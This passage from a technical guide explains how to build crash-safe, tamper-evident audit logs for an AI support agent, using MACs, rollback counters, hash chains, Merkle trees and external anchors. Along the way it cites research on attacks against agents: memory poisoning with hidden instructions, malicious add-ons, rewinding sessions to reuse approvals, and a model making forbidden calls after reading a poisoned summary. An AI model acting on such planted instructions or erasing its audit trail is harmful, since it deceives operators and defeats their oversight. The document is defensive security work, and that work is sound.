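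Other systems rebuild the session from a log. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) reports that Codex replays a recorded file, and that TapeAgents can resume from an append-only record of the whole session. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that keeps the session log outside the harness, the program that runs the agent loop. If a harness fails, a new one fetches the log and continues from the last event. In an earlier version, the log, the harness and the agent's workspace shared one container, so the session was lost if the container failed. A separate log is also better for auditing because a failure is less likely to destroy the evidence needed to investigate it.

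### The cost of syncing every record

Pillai and colleagues warn that syncing can be very slow on some file systems. LangGraph therefore offers three settings for when to save. The fastest saves only when the workflow ends or pauses, so a crash before then loses everything since the start. Another saves each step while the next one is running, with a small risk of losing the latest checkpoint in a crash. The slowest finishes saving each step before the next begins.

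The support agent can use the slowest setting with little added delay. Each tool call needs two syncs, one before the tool runs and one before its result reaches the model. Two are enough because each sync saves all the records written since the last one. If a sync takes 5 milliseconds, the two add 10 milliseconds to a call, while the model often takes seconds to reply. At 10,000 calls a day, the added time totals 100 seconds.

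A gateway that serves many agents may not have this option. At 1,000 calls a second, it would need 2,000 syncs a second, but a drive that takes 5 milliseconds for each can do only 200, one after another. Instead, the gateway batches the records that arrive during one sync, about ten in this case, then writes them together and syncs once. Each call waits until its batch is on the drive.

Batching of this kind adds a few milliseconds of delay but doesn't weaken the guarantee. In some logging software, "batching" can also mean that the program continues immediately and a background process writes the records later. This can lose the last few records before a crash, which are often the ones an investigator most needs.

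### When the runtime cannot write to the log

If the disk is full or the log server is unreachable, the runtime can either continue without records or refuse to act. HashiCorp's *Audit devices* explains that Vault, the company's software for storing passwords and keys, will not respond to requests when none of its audit logs can record them, because attackers could exploit such failures if Vault ignored them.

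The support agent should fail closed in the same way. Otherwise, an attacker who could fill the disk could switch off the audit trail and then steal the data. The agent has to stop reading as well as sending, because the runtime can't durably raise a flag for what the agent reads. The company can send new tickets to human staff until the log is working again.

Failing closed gives an attacker a way to stop the agent, and ordinary faults will stop it too. A second log on separate storage reduces this risk. Vault only needs a write to one of its logs to succeed, so an investigator has to combine the logs to get the full record. But if a write to one log hangs instead of returning an error, all of Vault's requests hang too, even when the other logs work. The support agent's runtime should therefore set a time limit for each write and treat a log that exceeds it as failed.

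The US security control on logging failures leaves more of this to the organisation. CSF Tools' *AU-5*, a copy of NIST's text, lists full shutdown, partial shutdown and a reduced mode of operation as possible responses. Full storage counts as a logging failure, and STIGViewer's *Response to Audit Logging Process Failures* permits overwriting the oldest records. Overwriting would be a poor choice for the support agent, because an attacker could have it make thousands of harmless calls until the records of those calls replaced the denial in step 4.

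A full disk is easier to handle if the runtime keeps some space in reserve. Before it sends an email, it should check that there is room for both the start and outcome records. Otherwise the disk could fill up after the start record is written, leaving the outcome unknown even without a crash. The runtime should also alert an administrator well before space runs out.

An operator must be able to stop the agent or withdraw its credentials during a failure, even if the log is unavailable. The runtime can record these actions afterwards. Vault makes a similar exception for the command that locks it, which doesn't pass through the audit system.

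Failing closed also depends on detecting the failure. HashiCorp's *Blocked Audit Logging* shows that if someone deletes Vault's log file while Vault has it open, Vault keeps running. The operating system still accepts the writes, but the file no longer has a name, and its contents disappear once Vault closes it. To catch this, the support agent's company could have the runtime write a test record every minute and have a separate program check the log for it. If the record doesn't appear, the program can make the enforcement point deny all calls.

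## Protecting saved state from alteration and rollback

State on disk survives a crash, but any program that can write there, which can include the agent's own tools, may be able to edit, replace or delete it. If the support agent's shell tool changes the saved "private data" flag to `false`, the runtime loads the wrong value at the next restart, and the enforcement point allows emails it should deny, even if its own code is correct.

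Pirch and colleagues tried such attacks on the four open-source agents whose logs they also attacked. They changed the configuration of OpenClaw and IronClaw, but not that of NemoClaw, which keeps its settings in a container image that the agent inside can't change. A malicious add-on could write directly into the saved memory of OpenClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. The memory test didn't apply to IronClaw.

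### Four threats to saved state

| Threat | Example | Main defence | Where the defence stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | Someone sets the "private data" flag to `false` | A separate account and a keyed checksum | Anyone with administrator rights or the key |
| Code in a saved file | Loading a checkpoint starts an attacker's program | A data-only file format | Harmful values still load |
| Rollback | Someone restores a checkpoint from before the courier's page | A counter or log position stored elsewhere | Whoever controls that other place |
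| Planted memory | A hidden instruction ends up in a case note | Labels that travel with the note | Text that loses its label on the way |

Deleting the state file does less harm, because the runtime can rebuild the flags from the log.

The easiest protection against editing is to run the agent's tools under a different operating-system account from the runtime, with no write access to the state folder. The folder's permissions matter as much as the file's because, on Linux, a program that can write to a folder can usually replace a file in it, even if it can't write to the file. A separate account doesn't stop an administrator, and it doesn't help if the agent has a tool that can change the runtime's settings through the runtime.

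Append-only permissions suit the log, because the runtime never needs to change an old record, but not a state file that the runtime has to replace at every save. Even in the log, a program with permission to append can add false records.

### A keyed checksum on each checkpoint

An ordinary checksum catches accidental damage, but an attacker who edits the file can recompute it. A message authentication code (MAC) is a checksum that depends on a secret key as well as the data, so an attacker without the key can't produce a valid one. The support agent's checkpoint could look like this:

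```json
{
  "session_id": "ses-5501",
  "policy_version": "14",
  "flags": {"untrusted_content": true, "private_data": true},
  "history_sha256": "e6a2…",
  "log_sequence": 15,
  "log_hash": "71fe…",
  "mac": "09b3…"
}
```

The runtime computes the MAC over all the other fields in canonical form, and recomputes it after a restart. If someone has changed a flag, the two values differ. The session identifier prevents an attacker from swapping in a valid checkpoint from another session that never read any customer records. The last log number and hash tie the checkpoint to one point in the audit trail.

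The MAC protects nothing if the agent's shell tool can read the key, so the key should be in a file that only the runtime's account can open or, better, in a security chip. A valid MAC shows only that someone with the key saved the checkpoint, not that its contents were correct at the time.

### Checkpoints that can run code

Some file formats can store instructions for rebuilding an object, including the name of a function to call, so loading a file can run code. *GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5* (2025), an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, describes this problem in LangGraph's checkpoint library. The library normally saved data in a binary format called msgpack but fell back to a JSON mode when msgpack couldn't encode some text. In that mode, a saved value could name a function, which the library would call when loading the data. An attacker who could get such a value into a checkpoint,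 for example through ordinary user input, might run any code on the machine.

The flaw affected versions of `langgraph-checkpoint` before 3.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64439* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the affected versions as 2.1.2 and below. Version 3.0.0 fixes the flaw by letting a checkpoint call only code on an approved list, and the developers deprecated saving in JSON mode.

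A MAC would not have stopped this attack, because the runtime itself saved the harmful value and would have computed a valid MAC for it.

A MAC would have helped with two related flaws that followed in 2026, one in loading msgpack checkpoints (GCVE, *GHSA-g48c-2wqr-h844*, 2026) and one in loading JSON, which affected versions before 4.1.1 (OSV, *PYSEC-2026-2573*, 2026). An attacker needed write access to the stored checkpoints to exploit either flaw, and LangGraph's developers knew of no real attacks that used the JSON one. The runtime has to check the MAC on the raw bytes before passing them to the loader, because an attacker's code may run during loading.

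For a new runtime, the safer choice is a loader that can produce only text, numbers, lists and true-or-false values. A format's name doesn't guarantee that its loader is restricted in this way, as LangGraph's JSON mode shows. Even a safe loader will accept a flag with the wrong value or a note containing a hidden instruction.

### Why a MAC doesn't catch rollback

In a rollback attack, someone replaces the current state with what *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) calls an "older but also authenticated version". Suppose an attacker copies the checkpoint that the support agent saved after reading the ticket, when neither flag was set, and later restores it. The same bytes and key always give the same MAC, so the old checkpoint still passes the MAC check. Adding a date doesn't help, because a runtime that has just restarted has no record of whether a later checkpoint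 existed.

The runtime needs a value that the attacker can't set back. The usual choice is a monotonic counter, which can only increase. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) describes a procedure in which the program raises the counter at each save and stores the new value with the state. After a restart, the program compares the stored value with the counter. If the counter is at 8 but the state has a 5, someone may have restored an old copy.

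An honest crash between raising the counter and saving the state leaves a mismatch too. The support agent's runtime can avoid this false alarm by using the log position as its counter and working in this order:

1. It appends the new records to the log and syncs it.
2. It stores the log's new position and hash outside the machine.
3. It carries out the action, or gives the tool's result to the model.

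After a crash between steps 1 and 2, the log is slightly ahead of the outside position, and the runtime can accept that. An attacker could remove those last records undetected, but nothing that depends on them has happened yet. For example, if one of them raised the "untrusted content" flag, the model hasn't read the page yet.

Hardware counters are hard to use for this purpose. According to *CRISP* (2024), the counters that Intel offered for its protected SGX environments were too limited to be practical, and those in TPM security chips are slow and wear out fairly soon. The counters in some eMMC storage chips last longer and respond faster. At 10,000 tool calls a day and two updates per call, the support agent's runtime would raise its counter about 7.3 million times a year. *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* proposes updating the counter only periodically, which saves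 time but lets an attacker roll back anything since the last update. A hardware counter also normally belongs to one server, which makes it harder to move the runtime to another.

A small service on a separate machine is probably the better option. It stores the latest log position and hash for each session and accepts an update only if the position is higher. Neither the agent nor the operator should have an account on that machine. The company also has to be careful with the service's backups, because restoring an old one would set every position back.

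The same protection should cover the policy and the runtime's software. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes attackers who reinstall an outdated program with known vulnerabilities to reach the data it protects. Someone who restored a version of the outbound email policy from before the company added the rule could send the customer's details without changing a flag.

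### Restarting the support agent

Suppose the newest checkpoint covers record 15, and the log ends at record 21, the start of the email. The outside service has position 21 and the matching hash. After the crash, the runtime takes these steps:

1. It compares the end of the log with the outside position.
2. It checks the checkpoint's MAC.
3. It finds the checkpoint's last record in the log and compares the hashes.
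4. It rebuilds the flags from the log up to that record and compares them with the flags in the checkpoint.
5. It applies the later records.

| Case | End of log / outside position | MAC | Checkpoint's flags against the log | Flags after restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest crash | 21 / 21 | Valid | Same | Both raised |
| Edited flag | 21 / 21 | Invalid | Different | Both raised, from the log alone |
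| Old checkpoint, full log | 21 / 21 | Valid | Same | Both raised, by records 10 and 15 |
| Old checkpoint, shortened log | 5 / 21 | Valid | Same | All treated as raised |

After the honest crash, everything matches and the runtime only has to find out whether the email went out.

If someone has changed "private data" to `false`, the MAC check fails. The runtime keeps the file for an investigator and rebuilds the flags from the log. An attacker who stole the key could give the edited checkpoint a valid MAC, but step 4 would still expose the edit, because record 15 shows that flag being raised.

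The old checkpoint, from record 5, passes steps 2 to 4 because it is genuine. It doesn't help the attacker if the log is complete, because records 10 and 15 raise both flags again in step 5. The runtime might not notice the swap unless it also logs each save. To remove the flags, the attacker must also cut off the log after record 5. The files on the machine are then consistent, and only the outside position shows that 16 records are missing. The runtime should then refuse to run any tools and alert an administrator.

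### Rollback through the rewind button

An attacker may not need access to the files, because many agent frameworks let a user rewind a session. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an employee who uses a manager's one-time approval to delete a customer's data, then rewinds the agent to just after the approval was granted and has it delete a different customer's data. In a small test, reusing the approval worked on both attempts when the receiving service checked only its signature, but failed every time when the service kept a list of used approvals.

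The operator's release for the courier email has the same weakness if its "used" mark is stored only in the runtime's saved state. The separate approval service should keep that mark so that rewinding the runtime doesn't make the release usable again.

A rewind can also leave an agent with a genuine result that no longer matches its files. Wu and colleagues used a malicious add-on to make the agent Hermes remove malware from a software project, scan the clean version and then hit an error. The user rolled the files back to the infected version. Hermes still had the passed scan in its history, so it released the infected project as safe. The remedy is to store a hash of the scanned files with the result and check it against the current files before release.

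Wu and colleagues restored a random checkpoint in each of 1,735 test runs. In 489 of the 694 runs on Hermes and Cline, the restored state combined parts from different moments. This never happened on LangGraph, CrewAI or E2B, though those systems had other failures. The researchers counted any state that could change a task's outcome as relevant to security, so many of these cases may be harmless. But they also built attacks from 30 of their findings, of various kinds, and all of the attacks worked.

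Companies sometimes need to restore an old state, such as after a bad configuration change. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* presents Rebound, a system that blocks rollback unless a policy authorises it. For the support agent, the outside position should never go back, even for an approved restore. The runtime can write a new record 22 that identifies the older checkpoint and the person who approved the restore, and keep every flag raised since that checkpoint.

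*SafeHarness* (2026) is stricter after an attack. Each rollback removes another group of tools, starting with destructive ones, until the agent can only read. Each rollback also restores the agent's saved memory and files, to remove text planted after the checkpoint. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

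### Memory that carries its labels

A saved note can be dangerous even if nobody has altered it. Suppose the agent copies `claims@courier-desk.example` from the courier's page into a case note as the courier's preferred address, and the note has a valid MAC. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that integrity checks can show whether a memory entry has changed, but not whether its content is harmful.

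The runtime defends against this with the flags it saves with the note. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) describes a scheme in which a session becomes tainted when it reads outside content or a tainted memory entry. Everything the session then writes to memory gets a permanent taint label, and the session can't send email. The support agent's rule is less strict, because it blocks outside emails only if the tainted session has also read customer records.

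*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) tested how much the labels add to signatures. In a scripted test with three kinds of memory attack, signatures alone stopped only the one in which the attacker's entry had no valid signature, because the agent or another trusted writer had signed the entry in the other two. Tracking which earlier entries each new one came from stopped all three. Another test, much like the case note, had a model summarise an outside document in one session and read the summary in the next. GPT-5.3-Codex made the forbidden call in 5 of 20 trials without a defence, and with tracking it never did.

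Source tracking has to follow the text through every rewrite. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) passed a false statement through a tool that the agent trusted. The attack always succeeded when the statement took on the tool's good reputation, and never when it kept the label of its original source. Keeping the label also made the agent ignore a true correction from a source with low trust.

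Ouyang and Hou try to reduce such false alarms by estimating how strongly each old entry influenced a new one, and passing on the untrusted label only if the estimate is above a threshold. This can fail after several rewrites. If the estimate is 0.9 at the first rewrite and falls by 30% at each later one, it is about 0.22 at the fifth. With a threshold of 0.3, the fifth entry doesn't get the label and counts as trusted by default. The support agent should use the simpler rule that any untrusted text in the prompt taints the note.

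Staff then need a way to clear harmless notes. In *PerMIT* (2026), no operation changes the label on an existing entry. After a person sees and confirms the exact text, the system saves a trusted copy next to the untrusted original. An investigator can later see who vouched for the address. Labels don't cover text that leaves the system, so if an employee pastes the note into a new ticket, the runtime has no record of where it came from.

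### When an attacker controls the whole machine

An attacker with full control of the runtime's machine can read the key, switch off the checks and write false records with valid MACs. The outside service will accept them, because they come from the right account and their numbers increase. Ouyang and Hou exclude this kind of attacker from their design, and Zhang has to trust any administrator with direct access to the runtime's database.

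The attacker still can't change the position and hash that the service already holds. If the takeover came after record 21, an investigator can check the denial in record 17 and the approval in record 19 against that hash. Record 22 could falsely report a failed delivery. The company should replace the keys, rebuild the machine, and restore the flags from a point before the earliest plausible time of the takeover. If that time is uncertain, it should raise every flag. For later events, it needs records from other systems, such as the mail server's log.

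## Making the log tamper-evident

The separate service that stores the support agent's latest log position can reveal that somebody has shortened or rewritten the log, but it can't stop them. A company can also protect its own copy by keeping the records in storage that doesn't allow changes. It is best to do both, because an outsider still needs a way to check the copy they receive.

### Write-once storage

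Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, explain that no cryptographic method can stop someone from deleting a log entry. Preventing deletion requires hardware that can't erase what it has written, such as a recordable CD or a paper printout. They mention Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer so that an intruder couldn't remove the evidence.

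Companies can now rent the equivalent. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends storing agents' compliance logs in S3, its file storage service, with Object Lock in Compliance mode. Not even the account's main administrator can overwrite or delete a locked file until its retention period ends. If record 17 is stored this way, the operator who approved the courier email can't remove the denial during that period.

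Write-once storage protects a record only after it arrives. A runtime often uploads records in batches, and an attacker can edit a batch before the upload. The company operating the runtime could also keep two write-once logs, one that includes a denial and one that omits it, and show a customer the second.

Sending each record to another machine as soon as the runtime writes it closes most of the first gap. Schneier and Kelsey consider their cryptographic method worthwhile only where no connection is good enough to send records continuously. A support agent in a data centre has a good enough connection, so its company should start by sending records this way. The company still needs cryptography for customers and regulators, who have no more reason to trust its second machine than its first.

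### A hash chain with one edited record

In a hash chain, each record's hash depends on all the records before it:

```
h(i) = H(h(i-1), record i)
```

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and the runtime stores h(i) next to record i. The first record uses a fixed value in place of h(0). The runtime hashes the canonical form of each record.

Suppose the operator opens the log file and changes "deny" to "allow" in record 17. A verifier starts from h(16), recomputes the next four hashes, each from its own previous result, and compares them with the stored ones. The values here are only illustrative:

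| Record | Content | Stored hash | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Ruling on the email, edited | `3f9a…` | `c281…` |
| 18 | Approval request | `8b04…` | `5e77…` |
| 19 | Operator's answer | `d61c…` | `09af…` |
| 20 | New ruling that allows the email | `72e5…` | `b3d8…` |

All four hashes differ, although the operator changed only one record. The first mismatch shows where the tampering begins. Deleting record 17 or swapping it with record 18 would have a similar effect.

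Some formats, including the one in Sharif's draft, store each record's hash in the next record. In Sharif's draft the hash covers the complete record, so if someone edits record 17, it no longer matches the hash in record 18. No later record contains the last record's hash, so an edit to the last record leaves every stored hash correct.

### Rebuilding or shortening the chain

A more careful operator could have avoided detection in this example. SHA-256 is public and needs no key, so anyone who can write to the whole file can change record 17, then recompute h(17) and every later hash to produce a valid chain. At the Flight Recorder prototype's speed of about 48 microseconds per record, rebuilding a chain of a million records would take less than a minute.

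Deleting records from the end of the chain is even easier. If the operator removes records 17 to 21, the log ends with the model's request to send the email, and the hashes of records 1 to 16 are all still correct. The process really did crash, so an investigator could easily believe that it crashed before the ruling.

Negi and Beshane (2026) acknowledge this limit in *PerceptFence*, which describes a system that filters what an AI assistant sees on a shared screen. They write that the hash chain in the system's audit log can detect changes to the remaining entries, but can't prove that the log is complete or that nobody has cut off its end.

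Sharif's draft partly deals with truncation. Each session should end with a closing record that includes a hash over the whole session, and the company should keep a copy of that hash in a separate system. The support agent's session crashed, so it has no closing record. In the March version, a monitoring program should add one afterwards, but if the operator has already deleted records 17 to 21, the program would compute a valid session hash for the shortened log. The draft also starts a new chain for every session, so deleting an entire session breaks no chain. One chain for the whole runtime would avoid that.

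Halo-record, a small open-source Python package by Brian Kuan, writes an agent's tool calls, model calls and approvals to a hash-chained file that anyone can check without a key or an account. To detect missing records, it uses an outside witness that periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash, according to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*. If the witness has stored a count of 21 and the hash of record 21, a log cut to 16 records is too short, and a log rebuilt to 21 records has the wrong final hash.

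The witness has to be outside the company's control, since otherwise the company could change those two values too. Kuan has an interest in this argument because he intends to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service, but the argument is correct. Adoption is still early, and Kuan describes most users as engineers and security researchers trying it out.

### Keys that the runtime erases

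A MAC, or keyed checksum, on each hash would stop an intruder from rebuilding the chain, but someone who takes over the runtime can read its key. Schneier and Kelsey solve this by changing the key after every record:

1. The runtime and a trusted machine share a starting key, A(1).
2. For record i, the runtime computes the chain hash h(i) and a MAC of h(i) with the key A(i).
3. It computes the next key, A(i+1) = H(A(i)), and erases A(i).

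An intruder who takes over after record 21 finds only A(22). To change record 17, the intruder needs a new MAC made with A(17), but getting A(17) from A(22) would mean reversing the hash function, which isn't practical. The trusted machine can check the original MAC because it can compute A(17) by applying the hash to A(1) 16 times.

Bellare and Yee (2001) also applied forward-secure message authentication to access logs. They aimed for forward integrity, which means that records written before a break-in stay protected after it, but later records are not protected.

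The guarantee holds only if no copy of the old keys survives. Erasing every copy is difficult because a solid-state drive may keep an old copy of an overwritten block, and a nightly backup may contain yesterday's key. If the runtime keeps the key only in memory, a crash destroys it, and the runtime has to agree on a new one with the trusted machine before it continues. A security chip that can update a key without revealing it would be a better place to store the key.

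Erasing old keys doesn't always make truncation detectable. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib et al., 2025) describes an attack on KennyLoggings, an earlier system that saved an unencrypted integrity tag with each record. An attacker can delete the latest records and present the tag from the last remaining record as the current one. The paper's own system, Nitro, keeps one running tag that combines all the records so far, and encrypts any copy it saves. To cut the log back to record 16, an attacker would need the tag from that point, but Nitro has overwritten it and erased the key to any saved copy.

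The saved copies also help an investigator tell which records are intact. If Nitro saved a tag after every fifth record and somebody edited record 17, the tags at 5, 10 and 15 would match but the one at 20 wouldn't, so the investigator could still rely on records 1 to 15.

A MAC has another weakness as evidence because anyone who can check it can also create it. A customer would need the company's starting key to check the log, and could then use that key to forge one. Digital signatures avoid this because the runtime signs with a private key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Sharif's draft allows an optional signature on each record.

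Signatures show who vouched for a record and protect it from a storage provider that doesn't have the private key. But the company holds that key, so after a leak it can rebuild the chain and sign every record again.

Schneier and Kelsey also propose that each machine record the others' latest hashes in its own log. The support agent's runtime could exchange hashes with the billing department's runtime every few minutes. An insider who rewrote one log would then have to change the other too, but the company could still rewrite both.

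### Tamper-evident logging under heavy load

Tamper-evident loggers can drop most of their records under heavy load. Zhao and colleagues ran seven stress tests on loggers that record system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system. QuickLog2, the best earlier tamper-evident logger they could find, lost more than 90% of its records in six of the tests and 31% in the other. Their own logger, Nitro, which they presented at the security conference ACM CCS in 2025, lost at most 2.2%.

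Part of the improvement comes from Nitro's use of eBPF to compute the tag inside the kernel, immediately after each system call. If a logger queues records first, an attacker who gains administrator rights quickly enough can change the record of the break-in before the logger protects it. Nitro also gives each processor core its own key and tag, so the cores don't have to wait for one another. On the 36-core test machine, Nitro's secrets took up about 1.2 KB, compared with 3.2 MB for KennyLoggings.

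The existing eBPF-based logger eAudit lost at most 5% of its records in these tests, but 10% to 52% after the researchers added Nitro's signing method without redesigning the rest of the logger. Nitro's compact format helps limit such losses. In a mail-server test, its records averaged 24 bytes, compared with 850 for the standard Linux logger.

The support agent's enforcement point handles far fewer events and waits for each record to reach the disk before running the tool, so it doesn't need this kind of speed. Nitro is more relevant to a second log at the operating-system level, where an agent's script can cause thousands of system calls in a moment. A variant, Nitro-R, removes repeated records before signing and cuts the added processor time by a further 34% on average. Removing repeats may be fine for file reads, but the company shouldn't do it to the audit trail, because two identical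 emails sent within a second are separate disclosures and both need to be recorded.

### Merkle trees

A hash chain is an inefficient way to prove to an outsider that a single record is in the log. To check record 17 against a trusted copy of the last hash, the outsider needs that record, the hash just before it and a hash of every later record, so that they can recompute the chain to the end. For a random record in a log of a million, that averages half a million 32-byte hashes, or 16 MB.

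A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The logger hashes each record, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, called the root. Here is the tree for the last seven records of the support agent's session:

```
                root
              /      \
            k          l
          /   \      /   \
         g     h    i     \
        / \   / \  / \     \
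       15 16 17 18 19 20   21
```

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the tree. For the denial, record 17, it consists of three hashes: the hash of record 18, g and l. The verifier works upwards:

1. Hash record 17 and combine the result with the hash of record 18 to get h.
2. Combine g with h to get k.
3. Combine k with l to get the root, and compare it with a trusted copy.

If anyone has changed record 17, the last comparison fails. The customer who received the proof sees only record 17 and three hashes.

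Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A tree with 20 levels can hold 2²⁰ (1,048,576) records, so a proof for a log of a million records takes at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, compared the methods on a log of 80 million events. A hash chain might need 800 MB to prove one random event, while their tree-based prototype needed 3 KB. The prototype processed 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 if other machines did the signing.

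A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains an older one unchanged. Suppose an auditor saved the hash k when the tree contained only records 15 to 18, and later receives the root for all seven records. The company sends l, and the auditor checks that combining k with l gives the new root. If the operator has changed record 17, the left half of the new tree has a different hash, and the company would have to break the hash function to find a value of l that works. When the older tree isn't exactly the left half of the new one, the proof needs a few more hashes, but never more than 21 for a million records.

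Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses both kinds of proof. It lets a website's owner discover a certificate that somebody issued without permission. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling note that the same mechanism can log any kind of data. They also specify a step that a homemade version might miss, in which the logger puts one fixed byte in front of a record before hashing it and a different one in front of a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record.

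Crosby and Wallach extend the tree to support searches. Each node also contains a summary of the records below it, such as whether any is a denial, and the node's hash covers the summary. When an auditor asks for all denials, the company has to provide the summary of every branch it leaves out, so the auditor can check that none contains a denial. Without these summaries, the company could return three genuine denials, each with a valid proof, and omit a fourth.

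### Two versions of the same log

The measures so far can still fail if the company forks the log, keeping two versions that are identical up to record 16. One continues with the denial, and the other with a ruling that allowed the email. Each version has a valid chain, tree and signatures, so a customer who sees only one can't detect the fork.

People outside the company can detect conflicting versions of the log by comparing the roots they have received. The roots will differ, and the company won't be able to produce a consistency proof from one version to the other. Crosby and Wallach therefore want whoever submits an event to pass the log's signed root on to auditors immediately. They assume that at least one auditor is honest, and stress that a log isn't tamper-evident if nobody checks it.

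Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that in Certificate Transparency, a dishonest log operator can show different people different versions of the log, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party unless some further mechanism compares what they see.

### Anchors and whom they require the reader to trust

An anchor is a fingerprint of the log, such as the latest chain hash or Merkle root, stored where the log's operator can't change it. The company publishes or sends only 32 bytes, so the records stay private. The kinds of anchor differ mainly in whom the reader has to trust.

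| Anchor | The reader has to trust | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signed digest | Whoever holds the signing key | The signer can sign a second version |
| Timestamp authority | The authority's key and clock | The company can get timestamps for two versions |
| Transparency log | The log's operator | The operator can show different versions to different people |
| Witness | The witness, or one honest witness out of several | The witness may lose its data or close down |
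| Public blockchain | The network to stay available and keep its history | The reader has to know which account belongs to the company |

AWS CloudTrail, which records operations in a customer's cloud account, is a widely available example of signed digests. As AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* explains, each digest lists the past hour's log files and their hashes, and includes the previous digest's signature. AWS signs each digest with a private key it holds for the region, according to AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation*. The customer's administrators don't have that key, so they can't edit a log file and produce a matching signed digest.

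AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* says it is computationally infeasible to change, delete or forge CloudTrail log files without detection. That applies to everyone except AWS, which could sign a different version. An outsider investigating the support agent will probably accept the signed digests as evidence, because AWS has little reason to falsify a customer's record. The digests would be much weaker evidence in a dispute with AWS itself. CloudTrail also records only operations on AWS, so the company would have to anchor its runtime's own security decisions separately.

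A timestamp authority signs a hash together with the current time. This proves that the log with that hash existed by then, so the company can't write a new version later and backdate it. But the company could prepare two versions in advance, get both timestamped every hour, and later show whichever one suits it. A public transparency log makes this harder, since a customer can look for all of the company's entries.

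A witness can prevent the company from showing different versions of the log to different parties, if the company and the customer agree on the witness beforehand. The witness accepts a new root only with a consistency proof from the previous one, so it can't end up with two versions of the log. The company's outside auditor could act as the witness by running a small program that receives the roots, or a large customer could do it for the agents that handle its own data. Using two or three witnesses protects against one of them losing its data or colluding with the company.

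### When a blockchain is worth its cost

A public blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers maintain together, so that no single party can easily rewrite it. The Flight Recorder by Bindschaedler and colleagues puts records into groups called epochs, builds a Merkle tree for each, and combines its root with the previous epoch's:

```
R(t) = H(M(t), R(t-1))
```

M(t) is the root of the current tree, and R(t) is the value written to the blockchain, which includes a link to the previous entry. If somebody deletes a whole epoch from the log, the link in the next epoch no longer matches. The blockchain doesn't store the contents of the records, so it can't be used to recover a lost log.

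Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend choosing the anchor to suit the kind of dispute. For an internal audit, a hash chain and write-once storage are enough. Two companies that already share an auditor may find a timestamp authority or transparency log cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. A blockchain is worth considering when the parties haven't agreed on anyone neutral in advance, for instance when one company's agent passes work to another's and the two companies have no contract about logs.

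The advantage is somewhat smaller than "no pre-agreement" suggests, because a reader has to know which blockchain account and which on-chain program belong to the company. The Flight Recorder relies on the company to publish this, for example in a signed statement. If the company reveals the account only after a dispute begins, it may have kept a second account with a different log. It should therefore name the account in its terms of service or contracts, where it could just as easily name a timestamp authority and a witness.

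The support agent's company doesn't need a blockchain, because it has contracts with its customers and probably already has an outside auditor. An auditor who stores a root every few minutes gives a customer nearly the same assurance, and the customer can ask the auditor questions.

### The Flight Recorder's tests

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how each layer of protection affects logging time and log size. They started with plain JSON logging, then added structured records, a hash chain, Merkle trees over groups of 100 records, and blockchain anchors, one after another. The table shows the results for logs of 10,000 records. The slowest 1% of records took at least the time in the third column.

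| Configuration | Median time per record | Slowest 1% | Bytes per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON | 20.3 µs | 0.03 ms | 272 |
| Structured records | 6.0 µs | 0.01 ms | 476 |
| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | 0.08 ms | 477 |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 |
| With anchors | 47.6 µs | 30 ms | 512 |

The full system adds about 27 microseconds over plain logging. The paper describes it as adding about 48, but that is the total time. The structured records are faster than plain JSON because they use a binary format. The occasional delay of 30 milliseconds comes from building the tree and signing the anchor after every hundredth record, and a production system could do that in the background.

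This overhead is small for an agent. At 10,000 tool calls a day and four records per call, the full system would take the support agent's company about two seconds a day and store about 20 MB. A single sync to disk may take about a hundred times as long as the hashing.

For the tampering tests, the researchers edited, deleted or reordered records at ten places in a log of 10,000, including the last two records. The hash chain alone caught nine of ten edits, nine of ten deletions and every reordering. It missed the edit and the deletion of the last record because no later record contains its hash. The 90% detection rate for edits and deletions reflects the places chosen, since a chain would catch a careless edit to any of the other 9,999 records. But the last record before a crash is often the most important one. In the running example, it is record 21, the start of the email.

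With Merkle trees, the system caught every change within a single log. That result assumes the attacker changes a record without recomputing the stored hashes. An attacker who controls the machine can recompute them, as the operator did in the four-record example, and rebuild both the chain and the trees. Only a copy or an anchor held elsewhere then reveals the change. In the fork tests, the system detected all ten forks with anchors and none without them. No configuration raised a false alarm.

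The researchers estimated the cost of blockchain anchors at about $2.30 per 100,000 records, or a fifth of a cent per anchor. They measured the computation used by 100 transactions on a test network, then multiplied it by assumed fees for a low-cost network built on Ethereum. With the fees they assumed for Ethereum itself, the same anchors would cost $6,885. For the support agent's 40,000 records a day, anchoring would cost about $335 a year on the low-cost network and about $1 million on Ethereum. Real fees vary, so the comparison is more useful than the exact amounts.

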